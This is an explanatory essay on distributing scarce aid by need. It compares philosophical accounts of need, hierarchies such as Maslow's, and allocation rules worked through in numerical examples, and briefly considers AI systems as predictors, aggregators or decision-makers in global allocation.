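# Distributing scarce resources across humanity by need: hierarchies of need, human rights and allocation by AI

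## The problem of meeting everyone's needs from too little

Distribution according to need is the principle that people should receive goods based on what they lack, rather than what they can pay or what they have earned. Governments and charities apply versions of it in hospitals, food aid and poor relief. The principle is easy to follow until there is too little for everyone. Then someone has to decide which needs come first and whose, and a system for all of humanity has to decide this across countries and cultures. AI systems can now estimate who is poor, combine many people's opinions and advise on what to fund, which raises the question of which of these decisions a machine could make and which it should make.

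Suppose a fund has 12 million dollars left for the year and three requests for it. The money could buy four months of food for 100,000 displaced people in Sudan, keep 60 clinics in Somalia open for a year, or pay for a year of primary school for 120,000 children in Malawi. These figures are invented, but the first two requests reflect real shortages. PBS News' *UN warns hunger will deepen in the Middle East* (2026) reports that in late 2026 the UN's food agencies placed Sudan and Somalia among the five places of highest concern for hunger. The World Food Programme's *Sudan fallout* describes shrinking food aid to hundreds of thousands of displaced people in Sudan, Chad and South Sudan. In Somalia, aid cuts have closed more than 200 health and nutrition facilities. Admissions of children with severe acute malnutrition and complications rose by 32 per cent in a year, and allAfrica's *Humanitarian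 Aid Cuts Leave Millions of Children Vulnerable to Hunger* attributes the rise to the loss of early care rather than to more sickness.

### Needs, wants and the vocabulary of allocation

A need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whether or not they want it. A want is a desire, and people want many things they could safely go without. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of young children, who often refuse the food they need. A preference is a want for one option over another. A goal is an outcome that a person or group works towards, such as finishing school or rebuilding a herd. People also "need" things to reach their goals, but these needs carry only as much moral weight as the goal does, so an arsonist's need for a match gives nobody a reason to hand him one.

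A satisfier is the good or service that meets a need in a given place. Rice and bread both satisfy the need for food. Everyone needs protection from threats to health, but sensible precautions for Inuit differ from those for people living where mosquitoes spread disease. Much apparent disagreement about needs is actually about satisfiers.

A person's need gap is the difference between what they have and what would fully meet the need. A woman who requires 2,000 kilocalories a day and gets 1,500 has a need gap of 500 kilocalories a day. The conversion rate is how much of that gap one unit of a resource closes. It varies from person to person, partly because bodies differ in how well they absorb food and medicine. Costs also differ. If a ration costs three times as much to deliver behind a front line as beside a main road, a dollar closes a third as much of the gap behind the front line.

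An allocation rule, such as "largest need gap first" or "equal shares for all", specifies who gets how much of a limited supply. A human right is a claim that every person has simply by being human, and that others, above all states, have a duty to respect and secure. A child in Malawi who needs schooling will come to harm without it, and if she also has a right to it, somebody owes it to her.

### Three conflicts that are easy to confuse

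When food and education compete for the same money, measurement alone cannot settle how many rations are worth one classroom, because kilocalories and years of schooling share no unit. Somebody has to rank or weight the needs. The choice is harder because hunger can kill within weeks, while the harm of a missed education builds up over a lifetime. Needs also depend on one another. *First Things First* (Streeten, Burki and colleagues, 1981), which draws together the lessons of a World Bank research programme on basic needs from the late 1970s, reports that extra food may do little for malnourished people whose diseases stop them from absorbing it. It also reports that a new water supply without drainage can spread disease by attracting germs and insects, and that basic education proved essential for meeting the other needs. A fund that spends everything on the most urgent need may therefore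 meet less of that need than one that divides its money.

People with the same need also compete with one another. Suppose the fund chooses food, and 300,000 people in Sudan are short of it, but the fund has full rations for only 100,000. Ranking food above schooling doesn't determine who gets them. The fund could help the people with the largest need gaps, serve those who are cheapest to reach, or give everyone a third of a ration. People also disagree about whether nationality should matter. Some hold that a state owes its own citizens a great deal, including expensive medical treatment, but owes outsiders help only when lives are at risk, as in a famine or an epidemic. Others hold that states must be impartial wherever needs are at stake. A fund for all of humanity has no citizens of its own to favour, so it cannot decide whom to help by copying what states do.

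What people need can conflict with what they say they want. The philosopher James Griffin imagined a group of scholars who must choose between a library extension and exercise equipment. The equipment serves a need, health, while the library serves only a preference. Yet it seems odd to insist on the equipment when the scholars value it less and the wellbeing at stake is their own. But deferring to stated wants is also risky, because people can adapt to deprivation and pass up chances to meet their needs. Development economists were divided over a similar question. Streeten and colleagues describe one camp that defined basic needs as the physical minimum that prevents ill health and undernourishment, and another that trusted consumers to judge for themselves and wanted them to earn enough to buy what they chose. A more interventionist camp wanted public authorities to guide private consumption,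 which supporters saw as education and critics as paternalism. Others wanted the poor to help design the programmes.

The opening example combines these conflicts, because the hungry people are in Sudan and the pupils are in Malawi. A mother with little money can weigh her children's meals against their school fees, and her own family lives with the result. Nobody choosing between food in Sudan and schooling in Malawi would live with the result in both countries. A survey might find that most Malawian parents put school ahead of extra food. That would be good evidence about what to offer in Malawi, but it would not settle whether the school places should come at the expense of rations in Sudan.

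### The steps of a global allocation

Any system that distributes resources by need across the world must take six steps, each of which depends on the earlier ones.

| Step | The question for the fund | Where AI could act |
|---|---|---|
| Define needs | Is a year of schooling a need or a want? | Aggregator of people's judgements |
| Rank needs | How much more does food count than schooling? | Aggregator, or decision-maker |
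| Choose a rule between people | Largest need gaps, most people helped, or equal shares? | Aggregator, or decision-maker |
| Measure | Who is short of food, and by how much? | Predictor |
| Deliver | Which route, which satisfier, which week? | Predictor, or decision-maker |
| Correct errors | Who was missed, and who can appeal? | Predictor, to flag likely mistakes |

The first three steps require value judgements as well as facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* illustrates this with interest rates. Economists can estimate how far a rise would slow inflation and how many jobs would be lost, but recommending a rise also requires a judgement about which matters more. Similarly, even with perfect data on hunger in Sudan, the fund would still have to weigh it against schooling in Malawi. If the fund repeats last year's split because people cannot agree on a new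 one, it is still choosing that split over the alternatives.

There are four competing families of views about how to divide scarce resources between people. Utilitarians favour whichever distribution produces the greatest total welfare. Egalitarians favour making people's shares, or how well their lives go, as equal as possible. Prioritarians give more weight to a gain the worse off the person who receives it is. Sufficientarians give priority to bringing everyone up to a threshold of having enough, and attach little or no importance to inequality above it.

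Planners can overlook such disagreements. The "count, cost, and deliver" method of the basic needs period had them count the deprived, work out the price of the goods that would end their deprivation, and supply those goods. This method starts with measurement and takes the definition of need, the ranking of needs and the allocation rule as given. Streeten and colleagues also reported enormous difficulty in reaching the poorest 20 per cent of earners, whom most delivery systems missed because of local power structures, market failures or cost. The steps should therefore include correcting errors, since a sound ranking and a fair rule do not help people whom the goods never reach.

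Two kinds of AI matter most here. A prediction model is a program that finds patterns in past cases and uses them to estimate something unknown about a new one. For example, given survey results and satellite images for some villages, it can estimate how poor other villages are from their images alone. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further, often on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions. If someone asks which request the fund should grant, it can give an answer and reasons, even though nobody has written a rule for that case.

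An AI system used as a predictor estimates who is hungry or where a harvest will fail, and people decide how to respond. An AI system used as an aggregator combines many people's rankings or judgements into one, which gives the designer of the method considerable influence. An AI system used as a decision-maker issues the allocation itself. These roles are less distinct in practice than on paper. An official who funds the villages at the top of a model's list without further checks has handed over the decision, even if the agency's rules require human control.

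### From Marx's slogan to capabilities

The best-known statement of the principle is in Marx's *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, an 1875 commentary on the draft programme of a German workers' party: "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs!" The slogan was never a method of rationing. In the first phase of communist society, Marx wrote, workers would receive certificates for the hours they had worked, and could draw from the common stock goods that had taken the same amount of labour to make. He saw that this would leave a worker with many children worse off than one with few. Need would become the standard only in a "higher phase", once "all the springs of co-operative wealth flow more abundantly". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on needs observes that, under abundance, the principle clearly requires giving everyone whatever would meet all their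 needs.

One part of Marx's scheme does operate under scarcity. Before workers draw their individual shares, society sets aside one fund for schools and health services and another for people who cannot work. Marx expected the first fund to grow as the new society developed, but he gave no rule for dividing it between schools and health services.

A century later, development planners tried to work out how to meet people's needs with scarce resources. The Indian planner Pitambar Pant had developed a concept of "minimum needs" in the 1950s. The idea gained international attention in 1976 at the World Employment Conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, where ODI, a British think tank, counted delegations from 121 member states. *The Basic Needs Development Strategy* (Emmerij, 2010) describes the method, which came from an ILO programme that Emmerij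 had directed. Planners specified the food, housing, schooling and other essentials that the poorest fifth of a population should have in 2000. They then calculated how large the economy would have to be by that year and how fast it would have to grow to reach that size. In most cases, it would have to grow by well over 8 per cent a year for 25 years, which was unrealistic by the standards of the time. Growth of 6 per cent a year would be enough if a larger share of each year's new income went to the poor.

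The World Bank took up the approach during Robert McNamara's presidency. Streeten and colleagues estimated that shifting 2 to 3 per cent of world income to the poor each year, and using it efficiently, would end poverty by 2000. But three-quarters of the world's poor lived in very poor countries, where the annual cost would be about 15 per cent of national income. The gap between these figures is a practical argument for allocating resources across borders.

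*The Basic Needs Approach* (2021) notes that the approach held policymakers' attention only briefly, but accounts of its decline differ. Emmerij blames the debt crisis and the free-market politics of the early 1980s, which left no room for strategies that relied on an active state. He says that what survived was a set of separate targets, such as primary schooling for all by a given year, without the economic plan that had tied them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead stresses a change in ideas, in which policymakers seemed to lose confidence in needs and turned in the late 1980s to a framework they thought more sophisticated. Emmerij had a stake in the programme's reputation, but the two accounts are compatible, since on his chronology the approach had already lost its political backing when the new framework replaced it.

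That replacement was the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which he first set out in a 1979 lecture, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*. A capability is a real option to do or be something, such as being adequately nourished. Sen started from the fact that people differ in how well they can convert income into capabilities. For example, a person with a disability who must spend part of their income on getting around can do less with the same amount. He objected that the basic needs approach focused too much on commodities, and that emphasizing minimum requirements could soften opposition to inequality in general. His followers added that the basic needs approach neglected people's freedom to choose.

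Defenders of needs had answers to these objections. The original lists included things that are not commodities, such as employment, and a needs policy can offer people options without forcing anyone to use them. Choice does not always matter, either; a village that gets clean water loses nothing when someone closes the polluted well. The capability approach also has to explain which missing capabilities justify help, since being able to buy a sports car is a capability too. Sen dealt with this difficulty by singling out "basic capabilities", and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later named ten that a dignified life requires. But drawing up such a list takes the same work as listing universal needs, because somebody still has to establish what people must have to avoid harm.

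## What counts as a need, and whether needs form a hierarchy

A list of universal needs requires a test for what belongs on it. The British political philosopher Brian Barry argued in 1965 that the idea of need could not supply one, because every statement of the form "A needs X" is incomplete without "in order to Y". Mary might need a hat, for example, in order to avoid sunburn. Barry concluded that needs carry no moral weight of their own and that only the ends matter. On his view, a fund that ranks food above schooling is ranking the ends that food and schooling serve.

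David Wiggins, another British philosopher, replied that the word "need" has two senses. In the instrumental sense, people need something for a purpose, which can be almost anything, including arson. In the categorical sense, people need what they must have to avoid harm, and that purpose is part of the word's meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a baby who needs a clean diaper, where nobody who knows what babies and diapers are would ask what for. *Basic needs in normative contexts* (Pölzler, 2021) adds the case of a hunger striker, who needs food despite having no goal of eating. Plants also need water, although they have no goals.

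Barry accepted that in core cases, such as health, the context leaves little doubt about the end a need serves, but he still thought all the interesting questions were about the end. Although Wiggins's reply shows that some needs do not depend on anyone's goals, Barry's point keeps some practical force. People need both food and schooling, so to choose between them the fund has to compare the harm of hunger with the harm of missing school, which requires an account of harm.

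### Which needs matter

Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, distinguished needs by how much control a person has over them. Someone who needs a sports car only because they want one could stop wanting it. An addict cannot simply stop wanting a drug, and a sick person needs medicine regardless of what they want. Frankfurt called the sick person's need non-volitional. He held that only the addict and the patient suffer harm if they go without, so his test excludes passing desires but still counts an addict's need for a drug.

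Wiggins distinguished features of needs that people often confuse. The badness of a need is how grave the harm would be if it went unmet, while its urgency is how soon someone has to act to prevent that harm. A need is entrenched if nobody can change the circumstances that create it, and substitutable if something else would do. The needs that matter most morally, which he called vital, involve grave harm, are entrenched and have hardly any substitutes. A fund that ranked needs by urgency alone, ignoring badness, would keep postponing measles vaccination, because a child who misses the vaccine may come to no harm this month but could die in an outbreak next year.

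David Braybrooke counted something as a basic need if a person without it could not carry out the tasks of a citizen, parent, householder and worker. He compared several existing lists and arrived at one that includes food, water, exercise and rest, but also companionship, education, recreation, social acceptance, sexual activity and freedom from constant fear. He set aside "adventitious" needs, which arise only from a particular project, such as a climber's need for rope. The four roles give planners something concrete to check, but a retired person who no longer raises children still has needs that do not come from working or parenting.

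The account that connects philosophy most closely with social statistics is by Len Doyal and Ian Gough, two British social theorists. They asked what people must have to take part in any form of life without impairment, and named two basic needs: physical health and autonomy, by which they meant the mental competence to deliberate and choose. These are hard to supply directly, so they added intermediate needs that contribute to them:

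- nutritious food and clean water
- protective housing
- a safe workplace and safe physical surroundings
- appropriate health care
- security in childhood and significant close relationships
- physical and economic security
- appropriate education
- safe birth control and safe child-bearing

Doyal and Gough also proposed measures for each of these, so that a government could track over time whether people's needs are being met.

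David Miller, a British political theorist, defined harm as being unable to live a minimally decent life in one's own society. He therefore distinguished basic needs, which are what people require for a decent life anywhere, from societal needs, which are what they further require in a particular society. People need food wherever they live, so it counts as basic. Being able to read is a societal need, which people have if their society relies on advanced technology.

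Food is a need on all five accounts, but they differ on the year of primary school in Malawi. It is on Braybrooke's list and on Doyal and Gough's. Miller would ask what a decent life in Malawi requires, and Wiggins's test depends on whether the child could learn the same things later or in another way. Frankfurt would ask whether missing school harms her, regardless of whether she wants to go. So the first step of the allocation, deciding whether schooling is a need, depends on the theory of harm that the fund adopts.

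### Shifting wants, biased lists and overbearing officials

Sceptics doubt that needs can be kept distinct from wants. Refrigerators, central heating and internet access were once luxuries, and many people now call them needs. Perhaps a need is just a desire that society has come to expect everyone to satisfy. Miller's distinction offers an answer. When employers and public offices move their forms online, a person without internet access can no longer apply for a job or a benefit, so the harm of going without has grown. Rising expectations alone would not have had that effect. But richer societies may have longer lists of societal needs, and a global fund that counted them all equally could end up paying for broadband in a rich country while people elsewhere lack water. Pölzler expects different lists for different purposes, and a short list limited to what a minimally decent life requires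 would suit many of those purposes.

Cultural bias is harder to rule out. Bedouin may say that they need camels and New Yorkers that they need mass transit, but both can be satisfiers of a shared need to get around. The distinction between needs and satisfiers does not help when people reject the need itself. Most needs theorists hold that a whole culture can be wrong about its needs, just as a diabetic can believe that she needs sugar when she needs insulin. A blood test can show that the diabetic is wrong, but no comparable test can show that a community needs formal schooling, because the answer depends partly on which kind of life counts as unimpaired. Pölzler also allows that differences in language and upbringing might give people from different cultures different psychological needs, in which case objective facts about harm would support different lists of needs in different places.

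Outsiders who can overrule people about their own needs can abuse that power. Griffin used his example of the scholars and their library to argue that people should weigh their own needs against the rest of what makes their lives go well. Sen complained that needs theorists treat people as patients to be looked after rather than as agents who can think and act. Watkins and Human (2022) extend the worry to AI in *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that a system that determined and prioritised a patient's needs would hold much more power than one that only offered options for care.

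Pölzler concedes that theories of objective, universal needs tend towards paternalism, but thinks several limits can contain it. People can help draw up the list of needs and demand its revision when new evidence appears. They can also choose how their needs are met, so schooling takes one form for the Yanomami of the Amazon and another in China, though nobody owes a citizen a diet of caviar. Adults may still choose to fast. If autonomy is itself on the list, as it is for Doyal and Gough, forcing help on people would interfere with one of their basic needs.

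These limits are a fairly good answer to Griffin when the people who choose also bear the consequences, such as a village deciding whether to spend a fixed budget on a clinic or a school. They do not determine how large the village's budget should be.

A related complaint is that help makes people passive. Adam Smith thought that nothing corrupts the mind like dependency, and that trade lets people meet as equals. Some needs theorists agree that states should create jobs and institutions through which people can provide for themselves, and avoid handing out food parcels where possible. That is good advice for a country at peace, but a displaced family in Sudan may starve before any jobs exist.

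### Three meanings of "hierarchy"

A hierarchy of needs can rank them by motivation, with people wanting some things more strongly than others until they have them. It can also rank them as prerequisites, where one need has to be met before another can be, or by moral priority, where one need has a stronger claim on resources than another. A hungry pupil in Malawi may think about food all day, and she may be unable to concentrate on her lessons until she has eaten. Neither fact establishes that a fund should buy rations before it pays for school places.

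The best-known hierarchy of needs comes from the American psychologist Maslow (1943), whose *A Theory of Human Motivation* ranked needs by "prepotency", or how strongly they motivate people when unmet: physiological needs such as food, then safety, love, esteem and finally self-actualization, the desire to become everything one is capable of becoming. A person who lacks food, safety, love and esteem will usually crave food most. Once food is secure, the desire for safety takes over, and so on. Maslow thought extreme hunger was rare in most known societies and warned against treating behaviour in emergencies as typical of human nature.

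Maslow's order was looser than its reputation suggests. He wrote that most normal people have all five kinds of need partly met and partly unmet at the same time. He illustrated this with an average citizen who was 85 per cent satisfied in physiological needs, 70 per cent in safety, 50 per cent in love, 40 per cent in self-esteem and 10 per cent in self-actualization, figures he called arbitrary. He also listed exceptions, including people who pursue esteem before love, people who create despite deprivation, and martyrs who give up everything for an ideal. The order describes what people want, but they do not always act on those wants.

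Meeting a basic need can also depend on things that a hierarchy doesn't place below it. Maslow named freedom of speech, freedom to seek information, justice and fairness as conditions without which people could hardly satisfy their basic needs, though none of them is a level in his hierarchy. The World Bank research that Streeten and colleagues summarised found similar dependencies among needs, so improving nutrition may first require better drains or schools.

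Maslow's own observations show why an order of motivation cannot serve as an order of moral priority. He noted that after long unemployment, some people lose their higher aspirations and are content for the rest of their lives if they get enough food. If strength of desire determined priority, their deprivation would have cancelled their claim to anything more. He also noted that people who have never gone hungry tend to underestimate hunger, so a well-fed panel that ranked needs by its own desires could place food too low. People may also feel no drive to prevent a grave harm, as when a woman has undiagnosed high blood pressure that may kill her.

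Pölzler points out that "need" means different things in Maslow's work and in ethics. Maslow studied inner states, such as drives and urges, while needs in ethics are relations between people and their surroundings. Even a perfect theory of drives would describe only the order in which one person seeks things. It would not settle whether one person's hunger should come before another person's lack of schooling, which a fund has to decide.

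Programmers can easily turn Maslow's motivational order into a rule. In a simulation in *Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023), an artificial agent always pursues its lowest unsatisfied need on Maslow's list. Lehman uses the order as a simple model of human growth and does not claim that it is literally true. An allocation program with the same rule would turn a rough model of motivation into a policy of strict priority for lower needs.

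### The evidence on Maslow's order

Maslow drew mainly on clinical experience, and said that future research would have to confirm or refute his theory. Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell reviewed much of that research in *Maslow Reconsidered* (1976). Ten of the studies used factor analysis, a statistical method for checking whether people's answers about their needs cluster into Maslow's five groups, and three used people's rankings of needs. Together, these studies gave the hierarchy only partial support. Studies that followed people over time did not support the claim that satisfying one need makes the next one more pressing.

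A textbook from eCampusOntario cites publications from 1980 and 1991 as evidence against the claims that a satisfied need stops motivating people and that only one need dominates at a time. The evidence against the second claim counts mainly against the popular version of Maslow's theory, because Maslow had already written that several needs usually drive behaviour at once.

The broadest test of Maslow's hierarchy came in 2011, when Louis Tay and Ed Diener analysed Gallup World Poll answers from 60,865 people in 123 countries, collected between 2005 and 2010. The survey covered food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy, and asked people to rate their lives and report their recent feelings. People tended to meet their basic and safety needs before the others, but each need was linked to wellbeing largely regardless of whether the others were met. Diener told the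 University of Illinois News Bureau that Maslow's theory was "largely correct", because meeting these needs went with happiness in cultures all over the world. He said the findings departed from the theory in an important way, because people could report good relationships and self-actualization even when their basic and safety needs were not completely met.

The two findings are compatible. People may usually secure food before esteem, either because food is more pressing or because societies supply it first, and still benefit from friendship while they are hungry. The survey did not follow the same people as their circumstances changed, so it is better evidence about correlations than about causes. Still, it does not support an aid agency offering only food on the assumption that hungry people gain nothing from company, respect or learning. Tay and Diener also found that people's life satisfaction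 depended substantially on how well their fellow citizens were doing, which a ranking of one person's needs leaves out.

### Max-Neef's alternative

The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef abandoned most of the hierarchy. In *Human Scale Development* (1991), he named nine fundamental needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. He held that these are the same in all cultures and periods, and only the ways of meeting them, which he called satisfiers, change. Apart from subsistence, the need to stay alive, no need automatically comes before another. He also suggested that a severe enough lack of any need, including affection or identity, can displace every other concern.

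Max-Neef paid most attention to how satisfiers affect several needs at once. Breastfeeding feeds a baby and also provides protection and affection. Other satisfiers undermine the need they are meant to meet, as when a country arms itself for protection and leaves its people less free and less safe. For the fund, this suggests looking for projects that serve more than one need. School meals in Malawi would feed children and give their parents a reason to keep them in class. A ranking that scored each project on only one need would undervalue these meals.

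Max-Neef's scheme is more useful for designing a project than for dividing a budget. Communities can use it in workshops to work out what they lack and which satisfiers harm them, but it gives less guidance on choosing between two good projects in different countries that compete for the last million dollars. His exception for subsistence also leaves open how far survival should come first.

### If survival always comes first

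Under strict priority, the fund would spend on survival until more spending could save no more lives, and only then on anything else. At first, this rule gives sensible results. Suppose the fund can spend its 12 million dollars in three blocks of 4 million, each of which could either prevent deaths or pay for 40,000 children to attend primary school for a year. The numbers of deaths prevented are invented, but they follow a common pattern, in which the cheapest ways to save lives run out first.

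| Block of spending on survival | Deaths prevented | School years given up | School years given up per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 million dollars | 2,000 | 40,000 | 20 |
| Second 4 million dollars | 200 | 40,000 | 200 |
| Third 4 million dollars | 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 |

Strict priority requires the fund to buy all three blocks. It would require the same even if the last block prevented only one death, or only gave one dying patient another week. Philosophers call this the "bottomless pit" or "black hole" problem. Pölzler's example is a costly treatment that would briefly prolong a terminally ill patient's life, when the same money could build a wastewater system that met the needs of many people who were less badly off.

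Some needs can absorb far more resources than others. A woman who is short of 500 kilocalories a day needs only those 500 kilocalories. Medical need has no such limit, because each new treatment creates another way to extend or improve life. The philosopher Clark Wolf has argued that the world has more than enough to meet everyone's basic needs, and that doing so would be strikingly cheap. That may be true of food and water, but it is hard to believe of organ transplants and every future therapy.

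One solution is to set a threshold, so that survival takes priority only up to a fixed standard, such as adequate food and a basic package of health care for everyone. Spending on survival beyond that threshold would compete with schooling on equal terms. This caps the cost, but it matters greatly where the threshold is set. A patient whose treatment falls just outside the package loses all priority, though they may die without the treatment.

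Weighting needs avoids the sharp cutoff of strict priority. If the fund treated preventing one death as equal to 1,000 years of schooling, it would buy the first two blocks in the table and spend the money for the third on schools. Strict priority corresponds to an infinite weight on survival. With any finite weight, some number of school years can outweigh a death, and critics object that the same arithmetic could let enough minor complaints outweigh a fatal one. The philosopher Roger Crisp, comparing a kidney transplant with the relief of a very large number of mild headaches, proposed combining weights with a threshold, so that trivial needs would not count until the serious ones had been dealt with. He acknowledged that the key question for this view is where the threshold falls.

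Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, suggested a way to set such limits. He imagined people buying health insurance without knowing what their own medical needs would be, with premiums leaving them less money for everything else. The state should then provide the level of cover that most of them would choose. Few people would pay heavily all their lives for one extra week at the end, so the method explains why the last block of spending looks wasteful. But it replaces needs with hypothetical choices, and because cautious people would choose more cover than bold ones, Dworkin had to stipulate that the majority's choice would settle the level.

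Other philosophers limit what can be asked of the people who would have to meet a need. Ralph Waldo Emerson grudged every cent he gave to strangers and asked, "Are they my poor?" A more moderate view limits our duties to strangers to cases of extreme need. Kimberley Brownlee disagrees, arguing that everyone has a duty to keep company with socially deprived people if nobody else has a special responsibility for them. David Copp and Gillian Brock hold that the weight of a need depends partly on available resources and on the burden of meeting it. On this view, a need can give others a strong reason to help without overriding all their other reasons.

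Limits on burdens help to determine how large the fund should be. They are less useful for dividing it, because once the donors have paid, the burden of an expensive treatment falls on other people in need. In the table, funding the third block means that 40,000 children lose a year of school. Strict priority looks generous only if those children are ignored, so the case for weights or thresholds is strong even if donors should give far more. But that case does not settle which weight the fund should use. Pölzler doubts that any simple principle can capture people's moral intuitions about such trade-offs.

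### Whether to rank needs or capabilities

Ranking capabilities would not remove these difficulties. The capability approach covers both functionings, which are the things a person actually is or does, and the options open to them. A woman who fasts and a woman who starves are both undernourished, but only the first could eat. A measure of calories eaten would miss this difference in how well off they are.

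Sen's basic capabilities narrow the capability approach to urgent claims, but they bring back the problem of setting a threshold. They cover elementary functionings only "up to certain levels", so someone has to decide how good a diet must be before a person counts as able to nourish themselves. Sen's worry about inequality has some force, because a list of needs provides no rule for sharing what is left once everyone has enough. The lack of such a rule matters less for a fund that cannot bring everyone up to the minimum.

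In practice, the two approaches often use the same data. The UN's Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, years of schooling and national income per person, grew out of the capability approach. Some researchers also use it to measure how far countries meet basic needs. Others have proposed using life expectancy alone, because they see health as the central need. Choosing an indicator amounts to ranking needs. If the fund judged its projects by life expectancy, a school would count only as far as it helped people live longer.

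A fund could reasonably use both ideas. Needs are the better basis for deciding whose claims come first, because they identify serious harm directly. Capabilities are useful for checking whether help has worked. For example, a girl in Malawi may have a school place but be unable to use it because the road is unsafe or she has to fetch water. A fund that only counted places would record her need as met.

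## Rules for choosing between people in need

Once a fund has chosen food over schooling, it still has to decide who gets the food. Suppose two people, A and B, each need 2,000 kilocalories a day. A gets 1,000 and B gets 1,500, so A's need gap is 1,000 kilocalories and B's is 500. An aid worker has 600 kilocalories to divide between them. Closing both gaps would take 1,500, so at least one will stay hungry, and the principle "to each according to their needs" does not specify which.

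### Dividing 600 kilocalories

Assume first that A and B absorb food equally well, so that a kilocalorie closes the same amount of either gap.

Under the proportional rule, each person's share of the supply equals their share of the combined gap. A's gap is two-thirds of the combined 1,500 kilocalories, so A receives 400 and B receives 200. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this rule to the usual view of desert, on which rewards should be proportional to what people have done. The rule fits needs less well, because A still lacks 600 kilocalories after the division and B lacks 300, which leaves A's shortfall twice as large as B's, as it was before.

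Under the equal-gaps rule, the aid worker makes the remaining gaps as equal as possible. A receives 550 kilocalories and B receives 50, which leaves each 450 short.

A third rule is to minimise total unmet need, the sum of the remaining gaps. When everyone absorbs food equally well, this rule favours neither A nor B, because any division that gives B no more than 500 kilocalories leaves a total of 900 unmet.

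Strict priority for the neediest means helping the person with the largest gap until it has shrunk to the size of the next largest, and then helping both together. A receives the first 500 kilocalories and the two share the last 100, which gives them 550 and 50, the same as under the equal-gaps rule. *On the Measurement of Need-based Justice II* (Springhorn, 2024) defends a similar condition, summed up as "neediest first". Moving food from a better-supplied person to a worse-supplied one reduces injustice, provided that the giver doesn't end up worse supplied than the receiver. By this condition, the aid worker should move from the proportional division towards the equal one.

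Weighted priority, which Crisp defends, counts a gain for more the needier the person was to begin with. The simplest version multiplies each reduction in a person's gap by the size of their starting gap and maximizes the sum. A's weight is 1,000 and B's is 500, so each kilocalorie given to A counts double and A receives all 600. A then lacks 400 and B lacks 500, which makes B the hungrier of the two. Recalculating the weights as the gaps shrink prevents this and again gives A 550 kilocalories and B 50.

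### When food does less for one person

Now suppose A has an intestinal disease and absorbs only 40 per cent of the energy in food, so A's conversion rate is 0.4 while B's is still 1. The rules that gave nearly the same allocations before now give very different ones.

| Rule | Food to A and B, equal conversion | Gaps left | Food to A and B, A converts at 0.4 | Gaps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares | 400 and 200 | 600 and 300 | 400 and 200 | 840 and 300 |
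| Equal remaining gaps | 550 and 50 | 450 and 450 | 600 and 0 | 760 and 500 |
| Least total unmet need | No single answer | 900 in total | 100 and 500 | 960 and 0 |
| Strict priority | 550 and 50 | 450 and 450 | 600 and 0 | 760 and 500 |
| Weighted priority, starting weights | 600 and 0 | 400 and 500 | 100 and 500 | 960 and 0 |

Minimising total need now favours B, because a kilocalorie closes more of B's gap than of A's. Critics call this a principle of efficiency that ignores the separateness of persons, since feeding B does nothing for A. Miller, in *Needs-Based Justice*, thinks the rule deserves more consideration. If it is unjust to leave a need unmet when resources could meet it, and a bigger gap is a bigger injustice, then people should presumably make the total as small as they can. He still rejects the rule, partly because it would give painkillers to Alice rather than Bob if she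 responded to them better, in effect rewarding her for her genes.

Strict priority has the opposite fault. It gives A all the food and reduces A's gap by 240 kilocalories, even though 500 kilocalories of that food would have fully met B's need. It would still give A everything if A's conversion rate fell to 0.01.

The equal-gaps rule produces the same division here for a different reason, and it can lead to worse results. If A could absorb nothing, feeding B would only widen the gap between them, so the rule would favour leaving B hungry, which philosophers call levelling down. Miller once gave the rule a qualified defence because he thought justice sometimes requires giving up a gain that would harm nobody. He now thinks that, where needs are at stake, this concern for equality must be weighed against a duty to help as far as resources allow.

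Under weighted priority, who eats first depends on how A's conversion rate compares with the ratio of B's weight to A's, which is one half. At a rate of 0.4, a kilocalorie for A scores 1,000 × 0.4 = 400 and a kilocalorie for B scores 500, so B eats first. At 0.51 A receives everything, and at 0.49 B receives 500 of the 600 kilocalories, so a small error in measuring A's digestion could change who gets most of the food. Recalculating the weights as the gaps shrink removes this jump. At a rate of 0.4, A then gets about 431 kilocalories and B about 169, leaving gaps of roughly 828 and 331. This is the easiest division to defend in the harder case, because it responds both to A's deeper hunger and to how little the food does for A.

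If two people arrive at a clinic with the same injury and one is much cheaper to treat, weighted priority favours that person, even if treating both equally would cost only a little more. People who think that equal needs call for equal outcomes will see this as unfair, and no choice of weights fully resolves their objection.

The aid worker also has to ask whether anyone could have closed a remaining gap before calling it unjust. Springhorn (2021), in *On the measurement of need-based justice*, holds that only avoidable shortages are unjust. His later paper gives the example of a castaway who needs 100 units of a good, has 50 and cannot get more. His situation is bad, but nobody has wronged him. By the same reasoning, a shortage is more unjust the more others have to spare. The aid worker cannot close both gaps with 600 kilocalories, but the donors who set the budget could perhaps have supplied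 more, which would make the shortage unjust.

### Counting the people helped

Unlike these rules, Nicole Hassoun's effectiveness principle gives credit for the number of people who receive something. It ranks the possible policies by how much weighted need they relieve and again by how many people they help, then combines the two rankings into a final score. With equal conversion rates, giving A all the food relieves the most weighted need, while the proportional division helps two people instead of one. If these are the only options, each comes first in one ranking and second in the other, so they tie.

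The aid worker could do well in both rankings by giving A 599 kilocalories and B only one, so the number of people helped may mean little. Hassoun's defenders could say that attending to even a little of someone's need shows respect for them. Miller replies that an allocator shows enough respect by properly considering everyone's claim, even if some people then receive nothing because others have stronger claims.

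Helping people to "meet their needs" could also mean meeting those needs in full. On that reading, feeding B completely achieves something that no partial help for A can match. Miller cites evidence from Weiß, Bauer and Traub that many people think this way. If a household needs 1,000 units of living space, people's ratings of justice rise sharply when it gets all 1,000. Yet an increase from 600 to 800 units probably helps a cramped family more than an increase from 800 to 1,000. Miller compares the question to owing one person £200 and another £400, with only £200 to pay them. Clearing the smaller debt may be satisfying, but he cannot see why justice would require it.

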